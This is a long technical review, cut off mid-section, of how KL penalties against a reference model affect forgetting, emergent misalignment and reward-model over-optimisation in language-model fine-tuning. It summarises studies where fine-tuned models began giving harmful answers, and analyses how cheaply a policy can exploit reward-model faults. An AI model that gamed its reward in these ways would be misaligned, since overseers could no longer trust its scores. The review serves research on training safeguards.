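Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why some ways of fine-tuning cause more forgetting than others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning on solutions from another source with reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the chat models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

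They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing old abilities, most steeply in mathematics. Using a larger model did not remove this trade-off on chemistry, where it appeared in supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

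Finding what predicts forgetting takes many more runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to answer pictures of digits with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

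The loss of clothing accuracy followed the same curve for both training methods when plotted against forward KL, KL(base‖policy), measured on the digits. This curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL did almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached 0.58 at most. For the language models, the R² with forward KL was 0.71. Divergence on the new task therefore predicted losses on inputs that weren't used in fine-tuning, which is necessary for a penalty on the training prompts to work.

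Because every digit has several correct answers, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which perfectly accurate policy is closest to the base model. This is again the filtered model, meaning the base model conditioned on being right. Supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned one retained as much prior ability as its teacher. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the final policy rather than on the algorithm used to reach it, though they come only from the small network.

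### Why learning from one's own samples stays close

Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just generated. Suppose B and C are both correct answers. The base model gives B 29 times as often as C, so on-policy training mostly finds B and reinforces it. It can reach full accuracy at a reverse KL of about 1.2 nats from the base model. Supervised training on data from a teacher who always answers C would reach the same accuracy at 4.61 nats.

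Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the base model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. Even in the three-response example, if the policy has one adjustable score per response, an average gradient step at the start raises B's score 29 times as much as C's. The policy would drift towards always answering B, which would put it 1.24 nats from the base model, compared with 1.20 for the filtered model. A policy can therefore lose nearly all its variety on a task while staying about as close to the base model as an accurate policy can.

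Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry task and found that forgetting depended on whether the model itself wrote the answers it trained on, rather than on whether it learned from wrong ones. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

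### Does divergence cause forgetting?

The main reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty for divergence, so they show that policies which stay close remember more, but not that forcing a policy to stay close would make it remember more. A high learning rate, for instance, might increase both divergence and forgetting. The experiment with labels from the filtered model comes closest to a direct test, because it changed the target and forgetting fell. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that individual updates that changed the digit predictions more tended to point more in the direction that worsens performance on clothing, but they acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain the link.

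In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship between staying close to the base model and forgetting less. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They too found that reinforcement learning forgets less. On Countdown, it raised the largest Llama model's accuracy by 60 points with no loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 26 points and lowered performance on other tasks by 36 points.

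Across models, methods and tasks, however, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight line with that correlation would account for about 27% of the variation. The figure is not directly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a curve, but individual cases also break the pattern:

| Model and new task | Training | Forward KL | Points lost on other tasks |
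|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Supervised, on its own earlier responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, on its own earlier responses | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, on a larger model's responses | 48.4 | 28.9 |

Response length may partly explain the contrast between the two Qwen models, since the divergence adds up over tokens. Length is less likely to explain the contrast between the two Llama models, which learned the same task. The same divergence in nats can come with different amounts of forgetting.

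The models trained on their own earlier responses suggest that choosing a nearby target is not enough if training doesn't reach it. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. In principle, this aims at the filtered model, the target that worked best in *RL's Razor*, yet these models forgot badly. They also diverged much more than the models trained with reinforcement learning (39.3 against 4.1 for the Llama model on general knowledge). Presumably, repeated training on a few fixed samples taught them to reproduce those samples instead of matching the distribution the samples came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new samples at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared.

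They also tested the penalty directly by running reinforcement learning with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Forgetting was similar, except when Llama models learned instruction following. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because the unpenalised models forgot so little that there was not much to prevent.

On-policy learning doesn't always prevent forgetting either. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation that used bell curves to represent old and new tasks, and found that reinforcement learning also began to forget as the new task moved further from anything the policy already did. InstructGPT learned from its own samples with a KL penalty and still lost 18 points on SQuADv2. Its reward model may have moved it further from the short answers such benchmarks expect than a reward for correct mathematical answers would have.

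Divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, particularly when comparing runs on one task, but a penalty that reduces divergence does not reliably reduce forgetting. The penalty should matter more in supervised fine-tuning, where data the model didn't generate can pull it far from its starting point. The clearest evidence for this comes from attempts to preserve good behavior.

### Keeping good conduct

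Most models that developers fine-tune today have already learned to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws could start giving harmful answers, such as suggesting self-harm, to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model forgets its safety training. If fine-tuning only undid that training, a misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model it came from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3. On the two larger sets of questions, most misaligned models also differed significantly from the pretrained one in how harmless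 their answers were. A return to pretrained behaviour is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original, aligned model on the customer's data.
- A feature-distance penalty does the same for the network's internal activations.
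- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, with a similar aim.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless instruction data, either at random or by selection.

For the selected version, they scored each harmless example by how much less likely deliberately misaligned models were to give its answer than the aligned model was. They kept the examples with the largest gaps and dropped refusals, which had made the model less coherent. Both versions added 5% more data.

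They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,400 subtly harmful examples in each of four fields: code, law, medicine and security. Another model then judged its answers to general questions and to questions in the same field. They wanted harmful answers within the field to stay common, because that would suggest that a defence lets the model learn from the customer's data. They also trained models on two harmless tasks, algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped (so "+" might mean "×") and answering questions in Faroese. The first three columns below average over the four fields, and the algebra column averages over three versions of the swap.

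| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions (%) | Incoherent answers, general questions (%) | Misaligned answers, same field (%) | Swapped algebra (% correct) | Faroese (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
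| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty computed only on the narrow training data did protect behaviour on other prompts, cutting misalignment on general questions by 92%. It also nearly halved what the model learned within the field it was trained on, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. In medicine, tripling the penalty's strength eliminated misalignment on general questions, but it also reduced the harmful medical answers the model was being trained to give from 36% to 7%, compared with 52% for a model with no defence.

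The harm is clearer with the swapped algebra. Models trained with the penalty learned essentially none of it, although they did well on algebra with the usual meanings. The penalty discourages wanted and unwanted changes alike, and this task requires changing predictions that the model makes with very high confidence. Faroese was also new to the model, which started at 0%, but there the penalty did no harm. The obstacle may therefore be contradicting old behaviour more than learning something unfamiliar. In a separate test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1.

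Kaczér and colleagues judge selected interleaving the best method overall because it prevented almost as much misalignment as the persona vector without hindering any of the tasks. Most of these scores come from single runs, and the ranking is less clear for a model with 32 billion parameters. With 5% selected data, 4.5% of that model's general answers were misaligned, compared with 2.8% with the KL penalty. Raising the share of selected data to 20% reduced this to 0.8%, and the model still learned the narrow tasks far better than with the penalty.

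Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the KL defence is fragile. After training with the penalty, a small amount of further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment on one topic and is more stable. If they are right, a company that applies the penalty to a customer's first round of fine-tuning would have to apply it to every later round.

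### When closeness protects old abilities

A penalty can preserve an ability only if the reference model has it, so a developer should check the reference first, especially after a round of supervised training. The training prompts must also exercise enough of what the developer wants to keep. Kaczér's narrow data exercised enough to preserve general good conduct, but InstructGPT's broad customer prompts didn't exercise enough to preserve reading comprehension, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a set of prompts will be sufficient. When developers can name the abilities they care about, mixing in data that cover them is safer than strengthening the penalty. It is also safer to test those abilities during training than to rely on the measured divergence from the reference.

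The penalty helps most when the training data come from another model or from people. When the model learns from its own fresh samples and the reward is a simple check, it tends to stay close to the base model without a penalty. Language drift, in which a model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary language, is also a kind of forgetting if developers count readable reasoning as an ability.

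Finally, staying close helps only if the old behaviour is worth keeping. Kaczér and colleagues assumed that their reference model was aligned, and staying close to it kept the model safe. If developers start from a purely pretrained model that imitates abusive text, the same penalty preserves that behaviour. The swapped algebra is a harmless example of the same problem, since the model could learn the new rules only by giving up the old ones. When the purpose of training is to make a model forget something, a developer who wants to protect its other abilities needs an anchor that leaves the unwanted behaviour free to change, such as data that cover only what should be kept.

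## Does staying close keep the reward model accurate?

The penalty probably does more than prevent forgetting, since InstructGPT's labelers disliked models trained without it even when pretraining data protected old abilities. It may also keep the reward model accurate. In the simplest pipelines, labelers compare responses written by the reference model, so the reward model learns to score responses like those. Its training doesn't control its errors on responses that the reference model rarely gives, and reinforcement learning can make the policy give those responses often.

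Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that a model receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as distribution shift, in which training uses the reward model's scores in regions where few labels constrain them. If that is right, the penalty should matter less when the reward model has learned from more comparisons, or from comparisons of newer responses.

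### How reward errors grow with distance

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the argument formally. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution of responses it learned from. The error in the policy's average reward is then at most

e · √(average of π/ρ over the policy's responses)

where π is the policy's probability of a response and ρ is its probability in the reward model's training distribution. The proof weights each training response by π/ρ, which turns an average over training responses into an average over the policy's responses, and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The square root acts as an amplification factor. It equals 1 when the policy matches the training distribution and grows as the policy favours responses that were rare there.

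Suppose the reward model learned from the base model's responses and scores A and B correctly, but gives C a 3 when C is worth 2. Because C makes up 1% of the base model's responses, the root-mean-square error on those responses is 0.1.

| Policy | KL(policy‖base), nats | Amplification factor | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
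| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.21 | 5.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Always C | 4.61 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reward model error that barely affects the base model's average reward has a large effect on a policy trained toward the incorrectly scored response.

Tang and colleagues split the amplification factor into a part for prompts and a part for responses, and a KL penalty limits only the part for responses. If labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts and the policy now summarises contracts, the reward model may misjudge the new summaries even if the policy is identical to the reference model. The reward model's accuracy also depends on the policy's distance from the models that wrote the labelled responses, rather than from the reference model. Developers often collect comparisons from several models, and the reference model may not be typical of them.

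Tang and colleagues also analyse clipping, a shortcut in how training software computes the penalty. The log-ratio ln(π/ρ) can be very large for a few responses, which makes training unstable, so developers sometimes cap it at a threshold. This reduces noise but makes the penalty too small for the responses that have moved furthest from the reference. In the β = 0.5 row of the table, clipping at 2 would lower the measured divergence from 2.2 nats to 1.0, because C's log-ratio of 4.07 would count as only 2. Sampling more responses does not remove this error. Tang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that it clips a small share of responses, and a smaller share as the number of samples grows.

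Even an exact KL penalty controls the wrong quantity, because the amplification factor depends on the average of π/ρ, whereas KL depends on the average of its logarithm. For example, a policy could give 10% of its probability to a response that has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and keep the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Its KL divergence would be only 1.06 nats, less than half that of the β = 0.5 policy above, but its amplification factor would be 100. This is a worst case, since the reward model may happen to score the rare response correctly, but it shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the reward model remains accurate.

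### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at any point.

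They used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence from the starting model has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. If u is the fraction of possible responses that score below a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula. This assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. Otherwise the formula is only an upper limit, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) states it as one. With only A, B and C to choose from, best-of-100 has a divergence of 2.7 nats,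 while the formula gives 3.6.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL, and with a and b as constants fitted to the data, the curves were

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. They expect the reinforcement learning formula to fail very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

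Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons instead of once made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so how far a policy could usefully move seemed to depend more on the reward model than on the policy.

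Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected.

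Their experiments with the KL penalty were less encouraging. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping it early would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

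Gao and colleagues also cautioned against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, presumably because much of the change it made to the policy had nothing to do with reward. Adopting a new writing style, for instance, can move a policy a long way from its starting point without changing its reward. A policy's behaviour can also change substantially at a low KL if the change is small and well aimed. A safe limit in nats for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score.

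### How much divergence can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and at most K nats of divergence, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Divergence beyond about log M nats brings no further gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to use it.

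This result comes from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. The gain then has two upper limits, and the lower one applies.

The KL divergence K between the fine-tuned policy and the base policy limits the gain in average reward, however good the data are. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the rewards of its choices follow the same normal distribution as the rewards overall, with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them, and it limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this limit is σ√(2K).

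The data limit the gain however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about the others, so their expected value is the average. The most the policy can do is always find the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these ceilings. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to produce a full ranking. For each prompt, their policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the best. With large budgets, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

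Suppose that 1% of responses are relevant to any one prompt. The ceilings meet at the following divergences:

| Comparisons (M) | Useful divergence, nats | Largest gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats, which in the running example corresponds to lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25. The last tenfold increase in the table raises the largest possible gain by only 12%.

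The amplification factor leads to a similar budget. For best-of-n, this factor is about √(n/2), and the reward model's root-mean-square error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Their product stays constant if n grows in proportion to M, in which case the KL divergence grows as log M. Without more data, the product grows as √n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss can grow this fast when the reward model's error is fixed.

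Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold gain it reached at any n.

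For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, √log M accounted for 98.9% and 97.2%, significantly more than log M did. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the fits to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M. These results are strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence that it grows as √log M rather than log M.

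The experiment also does little to test the advice about divergence. It fits the height of the peak but not the divergence where it occurs, and it reweights a fixed pool of responses instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from covering more topics. Real gold scores also did not follow a bell curve, and heavier tails in the rewards or errors would weaken the guarantee from a KL limit.

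The theory also doesn't explain why real curves fall after their peak. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so excess divergence neither helps nor harms a policy that maximises it. Real curves fall because real proxies give confident scores to responses that the data barely cover, which suggests fixing the scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that training with a smaller KL limit still maximises a misspecified reward.

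### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to label responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the final gold score is b·d·ln k higher than with a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new proxy and ran PPO with a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001). In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When each round restarted from the supervised model, the gold score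 stayed positive even at high divergences by the fourth round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the proxy more data. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first-round proxy had. This is good evidence for the distribution-shift argument, because the responses came from a different policy. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. The two became more alike as the policy approached the one that had written the labelled responses, then less alike as it moved away again.

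Fresh data did not fix a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's responses had lost much of their variety, leaving few distinct responses to select from during training. Restarting every round from the supervised model was the most reliable option, but it discarded what the previous policy had learned.

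### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can lower the value of responses whose rewards are uncertain, which researchers call pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak to provide pessimism, and propose adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this divergence is the average of π/ρ over the policy's responses, which also appears under the square root in the amplification factor.

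The two penalties differ most for rare responses. Without the chi-squared term, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R. Adding the term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit falls from roughly 485 million to roughly 21.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. Two rare responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response has a true reward of 0 and makes up the rest. The data may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model can easily swap their scores. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a policy trained on the swapped scores with a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 96%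 of the time. With the chi-squared term added, it gives that response about 0.5% of the time and the safe one more than 99%.

A stronger KL penalty also works fairly well here. At β = 0.15, the policy gives the safe response 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which, at every value of β, the policy either relies too much on the mistaken scores or learns too little from the correct ones.

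The χPO algorithm modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses ln(π/ρ), where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. χPO uses π/ρ + ln(π/ρ) instead, which adds a chi-squared penalty for leaving the reference model. It provably competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. However, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows, and the ideal penalty strength, β, depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. χPO also still keeps the policy close to the reference model, though it measures closeness differently.

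### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, question whether the policy needs to stay close at all. Their method allows it to move anywhere but steers it towards regions where the reward model is likely to be accurate. It maximises

average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average proxy reward‖²

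The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes with the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising large gradients favours flat maxima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model tends to be more accurate at a flat maximum, where small changes to the weights, and so to the responses, make little difference to the proxy reward. True quality should also change little between nearly identical responses, so if the proxy scores two such responses very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a flat maximum produces fewer of these pairs. The proof assumes responses that vary continuously, like the movements of a robot, whereas text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a reward model can be wrong over a wide, flat region, where the method would offer no protection and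 might do harm.

They tested the method on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge preferred to reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
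| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at every model size, though most of these differences come from single runs. In two more runs of the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, with new supervised and reward models, it beat the KL penalty both times. Its advantage over the other methods was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

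Ackermann and colleagues also stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalised runs still beat the unpenalised ones at all three sizes. This complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty only imitates early stopping. The results may have differed because Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch without PPO's limit on update size. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs had that limit, so adding an explicit penalty may have made less difference.

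In another experiment, strong gradient regularisation made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been on the starting model's. Neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did this. Moving away from the reference model therefore doesn't always make the reward model less accurate, and a penalty on distance also keeps the policy from moving towards responses that the reward model judges more accurately.

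### Why resetting the reference helps

A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy partway through training. In theory, a weaker penalty should achieve the same result. Each round reweights the reference by another factor of exp(reward/β), so k completed rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of β/k. For instance, five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.06.

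Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model and weakening the penalty were not equivalent in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used a gold reward model to judge the summaries, and reset the reference every 200 steps. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 68.5% to 76.4%. In a second family of models, the smaller one improved from 54.1% to 70.2%, while the larger one stayed at about 82%. Proxy rewards were similar with resets and with the equivalent weaker penalty, but gold rewards were much higher with resets. No fixed penalty weight β matched the resets, and lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference helped less.

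Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets regularise the gradient indirectly. At the start of each round, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, continued training moves the policy towards a flatter region, and the reward model's error on the policy's responses falls along with the gradient. The next round then starts where the reward model is more accurate, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region. Longer rounds gave better results, which supports this account. DPO gained little or nothing from resets, which they tentatively attribute to the lack of a separate reward model to exploit. However, the evidence is mostly correlational, and the last part of the explanation still relies on keeping the policy close to a reference, though a more recent one.

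Wolf and colleagues had poor results when they carried the policy forward between rounds, even though they gave it fresh comparisons. The policy had already over-optimised by the end of the first round. Ackermann and colleagues used short rounds with β between 0.2 and 0.4, a penalty thousands of times stronger than Wolf and colleagues used. A reset probably helps only if the policy is still good when it becomes the new reference, because otherwise the penalty will hold the policy near a bad reference.

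### When closeness keeps the reward model accurate

Staying close to the reference model helps keep the reward model accurate when the reward model is learned, stays fixed during training and was trained mostly on responses like the reference model's. Verifiable rewards are different because their errors don't necessarily grow with distance from the reference model. A developer who uses a public set of comparisons between other models' responses can't assume that the reward model is most accurate near their own base model. They can check by having people compare some of the base model's responses and measuring how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The training prompts also need to resemble the labelled ones, because keeping the policy close to the reference model can't correct for a change of topic.

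The right limit depends on the reward model and the training method, so a developer can't copy it from another project. Log M roughly indicates how slowly the limit should grow with more data, but the developer has to measure the constant by having people or a stronger model judge samples throughout a run and noting where quality peaks. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring divergence together with the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the responses with extreme scores. The extreme scores matter because a few responses with very high π/ρ can make the reward model unreliable while the average KL still looks small.

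If the developer can afford new labels, the case for staying near the original base model weakens. The policy then needs to stay near the most recently labelled responses, and the developer can update the reference to match them as long as they check each new policy first.

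## Does a limit on divergence prevent reward hacking?

A reward model that is accurate on average can still give very high scores to a few bad responses, and a hand-written test can contain a loophole that extra labels won't close. If the policy produces a response that exploits one of these faults during training, the reward makes such responses more common. A limit on KL divergence might stop the policy from exploiting the fault often, even when nobody knows the fault exists. Whether it does depends on how far the policy must diverge from the base model to exploit the fault that often.

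### The price of a rare behaviour

Suppose the base model exploits a fault in a fraction p of its responses and the policy exploits it in a fraction s. The smallest divergence that allows this is

KL(policy‖base) = s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

The policy pays only this minimum if it leaves everything else about its responses unchanged. The table gives the price in nats.

| Base rate of the fault | Raised to 10% of responses | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
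|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

A rare accident can become common with little divergence from the base model. Raising its frequency from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of all responses takes 3.9 nats, which is 0.004 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats over just 24 tokens, and Wolf and colleagues' policies exceeded 200 nats.

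Under a KL penalty with weight β, if all other responses score the same, the optimal policy exploits a fault in the reward half the time when the exploit scores β · ln[(1 − p)/p] more than they do, where p is the base model's probability of producing the exploit. For a 1-in-10,000 exploit, this margin is 9.2β, or 0.18 points at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The penalty depends on how rare a response is under the base model, not on whether it is harmful, so it discourages a correct answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts as much as it discourages the exploit.

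### Heavy-tailed errors

Some faults score far higher than others, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL limit still works when scores have no maximum. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

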